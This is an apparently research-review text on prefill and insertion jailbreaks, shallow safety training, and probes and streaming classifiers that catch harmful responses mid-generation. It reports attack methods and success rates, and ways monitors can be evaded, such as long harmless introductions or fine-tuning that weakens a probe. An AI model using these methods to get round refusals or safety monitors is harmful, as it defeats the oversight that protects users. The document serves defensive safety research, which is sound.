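Blocking prefill prevents outsiders from supplying the start of a response, but it doesn't change how the model would continue one. Anthropic kept partial prefill available to the automated auditor that tests Claude Opus 4.6, because it modestly helps the auditor draw out information about the model. Anthropic also tells the model that scores those tests not to treat what follows a partial prefill as an opportunity for real misuse.

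Developers can still put complete assistant messages earlier in a conversation. Someone could use this to invent a history in which the model has already cooperated with misuse. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to this, though less so than other models. Because the model then starts a new response, the attack tests whether earlier messages can change how that response opens, not whether the model can turn back once it has begun.

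### How well a forced start stands in for a natural one

A prefill experiment measures the chance of harm after a given prefix, but not how often the model would write that prefix itself. A model can therefore have a high prefill success rate and still very rarely produce harmful responses in ordinary use. If it would write a particular harmful opening once in 10,000 responses, and 42% of the continuations were harmful, that opening would lead to harm in only about one response in 24,000.

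The choice of prefix also matters. Qi and colleagues used openings from GPT-3.5, and Llama's own harmful responses might begin differently. They might include a warning or a vague first sentence, which could make a later refusal easier, or they might be so similar to Llama's ordinary helpful answers that the model would continue them more readily than GPT-3.5's text. The prefill curve is an average for one set of harmful openings, so its value at 5 tokens may differ from the value for openings that Llama would produce.

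Some models also react to the fact that someone else wrote the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (June 2026). They measured detection (whether a model identifies inserted text when asked) and resistance (whether its continuation abandons the position in that text). Their main test avoided harmful requests because a model might reject a harmful prefill for its content without recognising that it came from outside.

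The researchers asked a model about harmless preferences, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster video games, and kept only the questions it answered consistently. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice as roughly the first 25 words of the model's answer, as part of its reasoning, or as a complete earlier reply.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. Those figures are probably low, since the model had to answer immediately, without reasoning. With the most effective questioning the researchers tried, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

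Across models, the correlation between detecting the inserted text and resisting it was only 0.08. When the inserted text opened the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it but still went along with it in 28% of trials. In another 12%, it returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. Differences in style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected resistance. A researcher who only asks a model whether it wrote the text will therefore miss much of the effect on its behaviour.

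These results concern harmless preferences, so they don't give a correction for experiments with harmful prefixes. In a closer test, Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts in which the assistant had already taken seriously harmful actions. Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written 88% of them. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts that the model had written itself, so they couldn't tell how often it would also have denied writing those.

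If a model turns back partly because the prefill reads like someone else's writing, a prefill experiment will underestimate how often the model would continue a harmful start of its own. An unusually explicit prefill could instead lead to an overestimate, by committing the response more firmly than a natural opening would. Any error may be small for models as old as Llama-2, since only four of the eight models Wang and colleagues analysed detected insertions more often than chance.

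A direct check would start with harmful responses that a model produced without a prefill. Researchers could cut them at 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens, sample new endings, and compare the results with those from prefixes of the same length and similar content written by another model. The main obstacle is finding enough natural examples. At a harmfulness rate of 1.5%, collecting 100 of them would take about 6,700 responses, and it would take many more with a model that produces harmful responses less often.

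## Why a response keeps its course, and how it can be turned late

In the prefill experiments, starting a response with a few harmful tokens often led to a full harmful answer, even from a model that almost never wrote one on its own. Safety training may have taught the model too little about what to do after such an opening, or the model may tend to continue in whatever direction a text has taken, harmful or not. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have looked at how training affects later tokens and have changed responses partway through.

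### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call the tendency to continue autoregressive consistency. In their formal definition, a base model has this property on a set of responses if, for every response and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

P_base(y_{t+1} | prompt, y₁…y_t) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

Under this definition, the model assigns nearly all probability to a single next token at each step after some point t_c. Every finite response meets this condition trivially, because t_c can be the end of the response, where no tokens remain to predict. The definition is informative only if t_c comes early in the response.

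To see how well real models fit it, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a written refusal and harmful answer. They ran these texts through the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the probability of each next token. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions and levelled off at about 0.5 for both refusals and harmful answers.

A probability of 0.5 is far from near-certainty, and Lyu and colleagues present the result as supporting only a soft version of their assumption. It is also hard to interpret because a refusal can continue in several wordings. A model that gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5 might be almost certain to keep refusing, or it might be about to change course half the time. Token probabilities can't distinguish these cases, but resampling could. Most text also becomes easier to predict as context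 accumulates, so the rise isn't specific to refusals or harmful answers.

### Why later tokens may change less in training

Lyu and colleagues argue that autoregressive consistency makes safety training shallow. Their argument begins with how a token's probability p responds to a small change in its score s:

dp/ds = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so a small change in the scores hardly affects a near-certain prediction. More generally, if one token has a probability above 1 − ε, the combined sensitivity of all the probabilities to all the scores is less than √(2ε).

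Training changes the scores by changing the model's parameters. Let C be an upper limit on how sensitive the scores are to the parameters. Fine-tuning on a refusal minimises the sum of −log p over its tokens, and each token after t_c then contributes a gradient smaller than

C√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

For ε = 0.01 this is about 0.14C. The largest contributions should therefore come from the first few tokens of the refusal, to which the base model assigned low probability. The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimization, which has similar gradient terms for the tokens of both the preferred refusal and the rejected harmful answer.

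The argument extends to the rest of training because an update that mostly changes early predictions leaves the later ones nearly as confident as before, so the next update doesn't change them much either. The guarantee weakens a little with each update, but if the updates are few and small enough, the later predictions stay close to the base model's. Training would teach the model to begin a refusal, and the base model's existing abilities would complete it. Those abilities would also complete a harmful answer after a harmful opening.

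The measured probabilities don't meet the theorem's assumption. At ε = 0.5 the limit on the gradient is 2C, which is too loose to imply that later tokens matter less. A more direct measure is the derivative of −log p with respect to the token's own score, which has size 1 − p. If later tokens have an average probability of 0.5, this averages 0.5, compared with nearly 1 for a very unexpected token. So by this measure an average later token still has about half the effect of a surprising first word, and a refusal has many later tokens. Much of their effect may be on wording rather than on whether to refuse, but the theorem doesn't cover that distinction.

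Another, simpler reason, given by Qi and colleagues, is that fine-tuning examples seldom show a model turning back partway through a harmful answer. Direct preference optimization uses harmful answers, but only to make them less likely, and does not show the model how to turn back from one.

### Other explanations for shallow training

Young's explanation concerns training that scores whole responses, and it doesn't depend on confident predictions. Suppose the model is already certain to refuse but has twenty equally likely ways to begin its next sentence. The next token is hard to predict, so the gradient can be large under Lyu and colleagues' argument. In Young's analysis, the gradient for reducing harm is zero because every choice leads to a refusal. Conversely, a token with 99% probability can still matter if the other 1% leads to harm.

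Bach, Nguyen and colleagues give two other reasons in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026). They argue that the longer context before a later token dilutes its gradient, and that early tokens receive gradients from many parts of the response because they influence all later predictions. The dilution claim is doubtful, because a late token passes through the same number of layers as an early one and has direct access to every earlier position. Early hidden states do receive gradients from later predictions, but this need not change what the model predicts at the early positions.

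Bach and colleagues define a gradient for each position, but they report how far the predictions of a trained and a base model differ, which shows where the models diverge but not why. They also compare the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the chat version of the earlier Llama-3-8B, so some of the difference may be unrelated to safety training.

A test in which they altered the model's predictions is more informative. At each step, Bach and colleagues found the tokens that the base model favoured more than the trained model did, and lowered their scores further:

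new score = s_trained − α(s_base − s_trained)

Here α sets the strength of the change. With four harmful tokens prefilled, the adjustment reduced the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. The preprint *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that human raters judged the responses. The adjustment exaggerates what training changed, so it would have done nothing if the trained and base models had made the same predictions after the harmful opening. Safety training had evidently left some tendency to refuse at those positions, but often too little to produce a refusal without the adjustment.

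The training data may also play a part. *Shallow Preference Signals* (by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, a different team from the one that ran the prefill experiments) finds that the differences between preferred and rejected responses often lie in the early tokens. If a judge's choice is already clear from the opening, training on that choice teaches the model little about the rest of the response.

### Harmful text inserted into a refusal

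A response that opens with a refusal can still be turned harmful partway through. Lyu and colleagues tested this on 330 harmful requests. They cut a written refusal at a random position, added the first part of a harmful answer to the same request, and let the model continue. The attack success rate was above 75% for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, and it generally rose with the length of the harmful text.

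They also compared insertion with ordinary prefill on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had trained further on plain refusals:

| Length of harmful text | Inserted after part of a refusal | Placed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 76.6% | 75.3% |
| 50 tokens | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 75 tokens | 83.6% | 81.6% |
| 100 tokens | 85.8% | 84.3% |

The refusal before the harmful text gave the model essentially no protection, which is strong evidence against the idea that the opening decides everything. It also limits what autoregressive consistency can mean. If a response became harder to turn simply by staying on course longer, a long refusal should have outweighed 25 harmful tokens. The model seems to continue the most recent text rather than the response as a whole. But the rates average over all the points where the refusal was cut, so the longest refusals could still have given some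 protection.

The success rates are probably too high, because Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The rates therefore aren't comparable with Qi and colleagues' prefill results, which came from a stricter judge. Comparing the two columns is safer, because the same method produced both.

Refusals can therefore be overturned late, even though a nearly settled refusal rarely turns harmful when left alone. The experiment puts the model in a position that it would almost never reach by itself. Someone who can edit the response can do the same at any point, so a system that checks only the opening for a refusal would miss it. Training on inserted spans makes models more resistant to them.

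### Attention heads that favour continuing or refusing

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, searched Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the parts that make a model continue or refuse. They added the same short, compliant phrase to each harmful request, either at the end of the user's message or just after it, where the model treats the phrase as the start of its own response. Llama never complied when the phrase was in the user's message, but it complied with 16% to 58% of requests, depending on the dataset, when the phrase opened the response. Since the wording was the same in both places, the difference came from the phrase's position.

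The researchers then examined attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. They copied the output of one head at a time from the run with the phrase in the response into the run with the phrase in the user's message, and measured how much the prediction changed. Most heads had little effect. They then set the output of each of the ten heads with the largest effect to zero. They called a head a safety head if this made harmful responses more common, and a continuation head if it made them rarer.

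On the dataset where Llama had complied 58% of the time, removing three safety heads raised the rate to 75%, and removing three continuation heads lowered it to 44%. Removing three random heads left it at 58%. Multiplying the safety heads' outputs by five instead lowered the rate to 16%, and doing the same to the continuation heads raised it to 92%.

These results show that a few heads can change whether the model complies. But the model still complied 44% of the time without the three continuation heads, so other parts of it must also sustain the response. The researchers classified the heads by their effect on these attacks and then tested them on the same datasets, which may exaggerate the effects. They tested the continuation heads only on harmful requests, so those heads may promote compliance in particular rather than the continuation of text in general.

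The safety heads seem to do different things in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether requests were harmful. Llama identified 89% of the harmful ones with its safety heads and 51.5% without them. Qwen still identified 97.1% without its safety heads, but amplifying them fivefold reduced this to 44.6%, apparently by pushing the model towards answering "No". This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that recognising harm and refusing are separate in hidden states. All these measurements used greedy decoding and only 32 new tokens, too few to show whether a response turned back later.

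### How one answer affects the next

A model's earlier text also affects what it writes in a later turn, even when the two answers concern different questions. In a study of 22 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote the first answer for the model and measured the effect on the second:

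coupling = log-odds(Yes | first answer Yes) − log-odds(Yes | first answer No)

The two conversations differed by a single token. Changing that token shifted the probability of a "Yes" answer to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

The second answer didn't always move in the same direction as the first. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the question pairs had a positive coupling. Some negative couplings make sense, since a model that has called chess a sport might reasonably deny that it is mainly a hobby. But logic can't explain all of them, because in one model 12% of the pairs had a positive coupling when the system prompt described an opinion survey, and 81% did when it described a helpful assistant.

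Armstrong traced the effect to a direction in the hidden states that separates an earlier "Yes" from an earlier "No". Removing this direction across a band of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left most of it. Training changed the direction's effect. Shifting the hidden states towards "Yes" along it made a later "Yes" less likely for 49% of questions in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, but for none in the base version.

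So an answer already in the text can strongly affect the next one, but the direction of the effect depends on training and the prompt. This is a reason to doubt that next-token prediction alone makes a model continue the way it started. The evidence is indirect because the questions were harmless and Armstrong supplied the first answers instead of letting the models generate them.

### Refusals that wait for the end of a sentence

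A model can also continue a harmful sentence because the sentence is unfinished. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, report that when a harmful request stops in the middle of a sentence, models systematically delay refusal until the sentence ends. Training models to refuse such requests didn't carry over well to other subjects or other kinds of unfinished sentence. The researchers also identified individual units in the networks that affect whether a sentence ends or continues.

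Grammar is a likely explanation. Halfway through a sentence, only some words can come next, and the opening of a refusal is rarely among them, whereas almost any sentence can follow a full stop. The chance of refusing at the next token may therefore be close to zero while the chance of refusing eventually is still substantial.

An earlier version of the work, Kim, Park and Choi (2025), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models*, gives figures for 210 harmful questions. The researchers compared complete questions with versions that broke off just after starting to answer themselves. Another model judged whether each response stayed harmful or became harmful and then turned into a refusal. These are the results for the unfinished version that produced the most harmful text:

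| Model | Stayed harmful | Harmful, then refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 41% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4% | 26% |

With complete questions, the instruction-tuned Llama's figures were only 6% and 3%. When a response to an unfinished question became harmful, the instruction-tuned Llama turned back 39% of the time, Qwen 71% and Gemma 87%. The other Llama, apparently the base model, did so only 4% of the time. Safety training therefore seems to affect more than the first few words of a response, although a refusal after a harmful sentence may come too late to prevent the harm.

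The grammar of an unfinished sentence makes it harder for a model to turn back, but the model can still break the grammar or find a harmless ending that fits. In examples from Deng and colleagues, Llama-2 sometimes abandoned a sentence partway through to refuse. In another example, it completed the sentence grammatically with a warning that the request was unethical.

Readers also pause at the end of a sentence to interpret it as a whole, but the brain responses in the Dutch attitude survey showed that they start reacting before then. Kim and colleagues describe a delay in what the model writes, and its hidden states might reflect the harm earlier, as a reader's brain responses do.

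### Limited training or a self-sustaining course

Even without safety training, models tend to continue a response once it has begun. Base models usually completed a refusal when given its first few words, and what appears to be a base model in Kim and colleagues' test nearly always stayed with a harmful answer. Limited safety training therefore can't have created this tendency, though it may explain why trained models don't resist it more often.

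But training can weaken this tendency. The instruction-tuned models turned back from harmful sentences far more often than the apparent base model did, and Bach and colleagues could bring out refusals by exaggerating the changes training had already made. Both results are evidence that a response does not inevitably keep its course. So is the insertion experiment, in which most responses abandoned a refusal that was already established.

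The evidence best fits a combination of two causes. A language model by default continues its most recent text, especially within a sentence, and ordinary safety training gives it few examples of doing otherwise. Lyu and colleagues may also be right that this default makes safety training shallower, but the lack of examples could produce much the same result even if their gradient argument is wrong.

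The same default can make a model safer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request and an explicit decision before its reply, so that the reply will tend to follow the decision. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. Training had also made the replies themselves more resistant, so the protection didn't depend entirely on the decision.

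## What internal states show as a harmful answer unfolds

A model may continue a harmful answer because its hidden states don't represent the text as harmful, or because they do but this has too little effect on the next token. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by examining hidden states and token probabilities at many points in a response.

### Probes on a re-inserted header

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, compared two places to look for signs of harm in a model's hidden states. They collected about 20,000 harmless conversations from public datasets and 10,000 harmful answers from a GPT model that they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. They cut each answer at 500 tokens and recorded the hidden state of the newest response token every 25 tokens. At the same points, they copied the conversation, added the assistant header to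 the end of the copy, and recorded the hidden state at a token in the header. The copy looks as if the model has finished one message and is starting another.

A linear probe on the header states classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples correctly. Probes on the newest response token did worse in every model family tested, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek. Replacing the header with a plain line break also weakened the signal, so the header does more than mark a pause.

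The header signal strengthened as the response grew. When the researchers plotted Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states in two dimensions, harmful and harmless examples overlapped before the first response token and separated later, but only at the header. Such a plot discards most of the information in a hidden state, so a probe might still distinguish examples that overlap in the plot. *ForeSight*, for example, reports that hidden states at the first response token help predict whether the finished response will be harmful.

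The near-perfect accuracy may partly reflect the choice of texts. All the harmful answers came from one fine-tuned GPT model and the harmless ones from elsewhere, so a probe could score well by recognising that model's style. Style can't explain why the header probe did better, though, because the probes on response tokens could have used it too. Tests with jailbreak prompts are better evidence because each model wrote its own answer. Checking the response every 25 tokens with the header probe cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Gemma-2-9B from 76.5% to 2.0%.

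### Turning the signal into a refusal

Zhang and colleagues built two safeguards on the header. The first copies the response so far at regular intervals, adds the header to the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system shows it to the user and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original response. The second applies the probe to the header state and stops the response if the probe detects harm. Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds.

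The main test began responses with long harmful answers from the fine-tuned GPT model. These results are for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 harmful tokens at the start of the response. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests and seven ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Safeguard | Harmful starts refused or stopped | Ordinary tasks refused or flagged | XSTest refused or flagged |
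|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 0–1.5% | 14.0% |
| Training to turn back after a harmful start | 47.0–61.3% | 0–2.0% | 12.8% |
| Trial continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 0–0.6% | 6.2% |
| Header probe | 99.7–100% | 0–1.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 0.1–13.2% | 1.3% |

The probe wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of harmless responses, fewer than its accuracy might suggest. If each check independently flagged 0.5% of harmless texts, 20 checks would flag about 10% of harmless responses. The probe therefore either makes fewer errors on these tasks or makes them repeatedly in the same few responses.

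The rows don't all measure the same thing. For the two versions of Gemma without an added check, the researchers searched the next 50 tokens for stock phrases such as "I cannot". This method counts a harmless continuation without such a phrase as a failure, along with any refusal that comes after those 50 tokens. A refusal rate near 0% therefore doesn't mean that nearly every continuation was harmful. For the probe, the researchers counted whether it flagged the harmful text already in place, regardless of what the model would have written next. The gap between 0% and 100% is therefore partly due to comparing a model's behaviour with a classifier's output.

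The XSTest column has a similar problem. The 14.0% is Gemma's own refusal rate, whereas the figures for the trial continuation, the probe and Llama Guard include only the alarms those methods raised. So the column doesn't show that adding a probe makes Gemma refuse fewer harmless requests.

### A standing judgement or a new question

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models recognise harm throughout a harmful answer and that the header gives access to this recognition. But the header may instead pose a new question. Safety training teaches a model to refuse directly after the header, and re-inserting it puts the model back in that position with a harmful answer in view. The two relevant probabilities are

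P(refusal | prompt, prefix) and P(refusal | prompt, prefix, header)

The probability can be close to 1 with the header and close to 0 without it, even if the model had not assessed harm before the header. The header's hidden state draws on the states of all earlier tokens, so those states must already contain the necessary information in some form, possibly one as basic as the words themselves.

One prompt tested on Gemma-2 favours the idea of a new question. The researchers tracked several features associated with refusal and found them almost inactive throughout a harmful answer, then strongly active at the re-inserted header. However, the features came from a tool built for the base version of Gemma. They also relate only to refusal, and features for harm could have been active all along, since Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

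Another test has the same ambiguity. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, add the first words of a disclaimer to an unfinished response and measure how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this continuation was generally more likely after harmful text than after harmless text. The probabilities for the two groups overlapped considerably when measured at the end of the response, but much less when the researchers used the highest value from any point in the response. In responses to one kind of attack, the probability was highest just after the harmful passage and lower later on.

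This result is compatible with the header probe still working after 2,500 tokens, because the answers in that test remained harmful to the end, so the check never came long after the harmful text. Both results are consistent with a signal that depends mainly on recent text.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues turned the disclaimer test into a safeguard by training a copy of the model to give a clearer signal and checking a random 20% of positions. Across seven kinds of attack, the share that failed against Qwen rose from 31.0% to 95.1%. They say the original model failed to refuse because the pull towards fluent continuation overrode its awareness of harm. The disclaimer test shows that the harmfulness of the text affects some of the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that fluency prevents refusal.

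### Harm in ordinary response tokens

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides better evidence that a model's hidden states reflect harm without a new question being inserted. The researchers trained a linear probe to read Claude's hidden states at every token of an exchange and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, almost as low as with a separate classifier built from a small Claude model.

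Ordinary response tokens therefore carry a usable signal, at least in Claude Sonnet 4. Cunningham and colleagues read all the model's layers at once and averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training. The probe performed worse with fewer layers or without averaging. Zhang and colleagues read one layer at one token, which may be why their probes on response tokens did comparatively badly.

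The training method also bears on what such a probe detects. The labels covered whole exchanges, so they didn't say where the harm began. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. As a forecast of the outcome that is correct, but the text so far is harmless and a safeguard shouldn't stop it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each position t by

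w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

Here z_t is the averaged score for harm at position t, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. With τ = 1, a position that scores 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. Training barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. The weighting therefore trains the probe to detect harm already in the text, whereas equal weights would train it to predict how the response will end.

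### How much of a response a classifier needs

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (October 2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues tested how early a classifier can predict from the text alone whether a response will be harmful. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and collected 41,944 pairs of prompt and response. A language model judged 1,535 of the responses (3.7%) harmful. That model and two human annotators all agreed on 90% of a sample of 1,050 pairs.

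The prompt was a poor predictor of whether a response would be harmful. About half the prompts were labeled "malicious" in their source datasets, but only 509 led to a harmful response from any model, and only 18 led to one from all seven.

The researchers fine-tuned five classifiers on full responses, then tested them on only the first 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of each response. They scored the classifiers by AUPRC, which combines the share of flagged responses that are harmful with the share of harmful responses that are flagged, across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing here would score about 0.04. Given the first 30% of each response, the classifiers scored about 85% to 95% as high as they did on full responses.

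Some of that performance came from the prompt. Four of the classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on the prompt alone, which is 55% to 72% of their scores with the full text. Llama Guard 3 shows the contribution of the response more clearly, because its score rose from 0.05 with the prompt alone to about 0.78 with 30% of the response and 0.885 with all of it.

The early signal may also reflect whether the model refused, rather than harmful content. Most responses to malicious prompts were safe, and many presumably opened with a refusal, so a classifier could do well by telling refusals from agreement. An attacker could defeat such a classifier with a long harmless introduction, as Mishra and colleagues mention. They did not run a complete monitor that stops responses. Such a monitor couldn't wait for the 30% mark, because a response's length isn't known until it ends.

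### The margin between compliance and refusal

Token scores offer a view between the visible text and the hidden states. Park, Park and colleagues, in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, compiled one list of words typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and another typical of refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". At each step t they averaged the ten highest token scores from each list and took the difference:

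S_t = average compliance score − average refusal score

The margin is positive when the model favours compliance and negative when it favours refusal, whichever token it writes. The researchers recorded the margin for 720 responses by four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters under three kinds of attack. The margin started positive but averaged below zero over the response in 40.0% of failed attacks, compared with 7.7% of successful ones.

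The average margin over the first five tokens separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.77, only slightly better than a simple search for refusal keywords, which scored 0.75. Pooling the models and attacks also raised the margin's AUROC, because some combinations succeed much more often than others. Within a single combination of model and attack, the average AUROC was 0.72, and for one attack on Qwen2.5-7B it was only 0.55.

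Park and colleagues also compared the margin with each model's refusal direction. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the hidden state tended to be further along that direction when the margin was lower. The relationship was strong in Llama-3.1-8B, where the margin tended to change one step before the hidden state did, probably because the margin affects which token the model writes, which then affects the next hidden state. In Qwen the relationship averaged about zero, so the same word lists don't work equally well for every model.

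A rule based on the margin stopped a response if no preference for refusal had appeared within five tokens. It reduced the average attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1% without stopping any plainly worded harmless request. But it stopped 46.0% of harmless requests that the researchers had put into the same formats as the attacks. A stricter version that also took account of the margin before the first token stopped 12.6% of these. The rule had no effect on attacks spread over several messages. The rule seems to respond to the format of certain attacks as much as to a model's movement towards harm.

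### Stopping a response as it is written

A streaming classifier reads a response while the model is still writing it and can stop the rest. If it takes longer to judge a token than the model takes to write one, the system has to delay the text or let some of it through unchecked. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses this as a ratio:

ρ = time per classifier decision / time per generated token

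If ρ is below 1, the check on one token finishes before the next token is ready. In that work, Llama3-8B-Instruct took 9.8 milliseconds to generate each token, and the 70-billion-parameter version took 99.2. The classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) takes about 22 milliseconds per token, so on comparable hardware it could keep up with the larger model but not the smaller one.

Checking less often is another solution. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks chunks of about ten tokens and holds each chunk back until it passes. Waiting for every check would add 576 milliseconds to a 16-chunk response. If the model writes the next chunk during the check, the added delay is 36 milliseconds at ordinary speeds.

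Training a streaming classifier requires labels that mark where a response becomes harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team, describes a method that closely resembles the resampling test. For each prefix of a harmful response, several language models write continuations, and a classifier judges the completed texts. The first condition is that the classifier rates at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial. The second is that another model, reading only the prefix, judges it already unsafe. The method labels the response harmful from the first token at which the prefix meets both conditions.

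The team added the check on the prefix because models often continue harmless text in a harmful way. In such cases, the outcome may be nearly settled before any harmful text appears. The resulting classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, aims to detect the harmful text, so it may flag a response only after the commitment point.

It flags a response only when two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial. A classifier that wrongly flags one token in a thousand at random would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of harmless 1,000-token responses. Requiring two flagged tokens in a row would reduce this to about 0.1%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual benefit is smaller, but some such rule is necessary when a single alarm ends the response.

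To measure how quickly Qwen3Guard-Stream detects a problem, human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 responses. The classifier's first flag fell in that sentence in about 86% of cases. It was slower on responses that included the model's reasoning, detecting the problem within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Although it judges unfinished text, its F1 score on standard tests was only about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete responses.

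*NExT-Guard* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Its annotators marked individual harmful tokens in 300 responses, and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to intervene before the first of them. The two findings are partly compatible, since a flag can fall in the right sentence but before the harmful words. The test also covered only responses in which the harmful part was easy to locate, and the paper was promoting a rival classifier. Early alarms are still a concern, though. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out that a classifier can appear to detect harm quickly when it is only reacting to a harmful request or a suspicious early word. Its benchmark therefore includes harmful responses that begin with a long safe passage.

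In Anthropic's two-stage system, the probe on Claude's hidden states checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Nobody established how many of those flags were correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of queries wrongly flagged.

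Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got answers to all eight at that level. These results reveal little about how long the classifier takes to flag a harmful answer, because the tests of the probe counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after some harmful detail had appeared. The researchers acknowledge that this way of counting may understate how often attacks succeed.

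False-alarm rates also depend on the kind of request. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes that read only the prompt flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and that a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't suit another.

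### Registering harm without acting on it

A separate safeguard can stop a response whether or not the model would have stopped on its own, but it doesn't explain why a model whose hidden states distinguish harmful text keeps writing it. In some models, beginning a new turn is enough to produce a refusal. When Zhang and colleagues started Claude Sonnet 4's responses with long harmful text, it refused no more than about 15% of the time. Adding another assistant message after the harmful text, which makes the model begin a new turn, raised the refusal rate to at least 90%.

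*Recoverable but Unused* (2026) finds a similar gap with harmful requests rewritten in unfamiliar scripts or spellings. Models could often work out what these requests meant but answered them anyway. When a model was told to decode the request before answering, it refused much more often if it decoded the text accurately. The model already had the information and the ability to refuse, and the decoding step led it to use them together.

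A new turn doesn't always close the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 98.0% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Ministral-8B. The header probe missed only 2.0%, but the trial continuation missed 60.0%, so the model often failed to refuse even at the position where harm was easiest to detect. Ministral seems to lack a strong enough tendency to refuse.

Further training can also make the probe less effective. After 200 steps of fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on harmless instructions, one kind of jailbreak got past the header probe 42% of the time, up from 2%. Turning off the fine-tuned changes while the probe read the header lowered the rate to 28%, which suggests the training had altered both the signal and the text the model wrote.

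## Recovery from a harmful start

An outside monitor can stop a harmful answer, but a model can also turn back partway through. It may do so spontaneously, without having been trained specifically to recover. Developers can also train a model to follow harmful text with a refusal, which leaves the harmful text in the response. Or they can train it to produce a signal that makes the surrounding software delete the harmful text, and the model then starts again or writes a replacement.

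### Spontaneous recovery

Kim and colleagues found, using unfinished questions, that ordinary safety training already produces some recovery. In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested whether ten safety-tuned models could steer away from harmful text unaided, and found that this ability varied between models.

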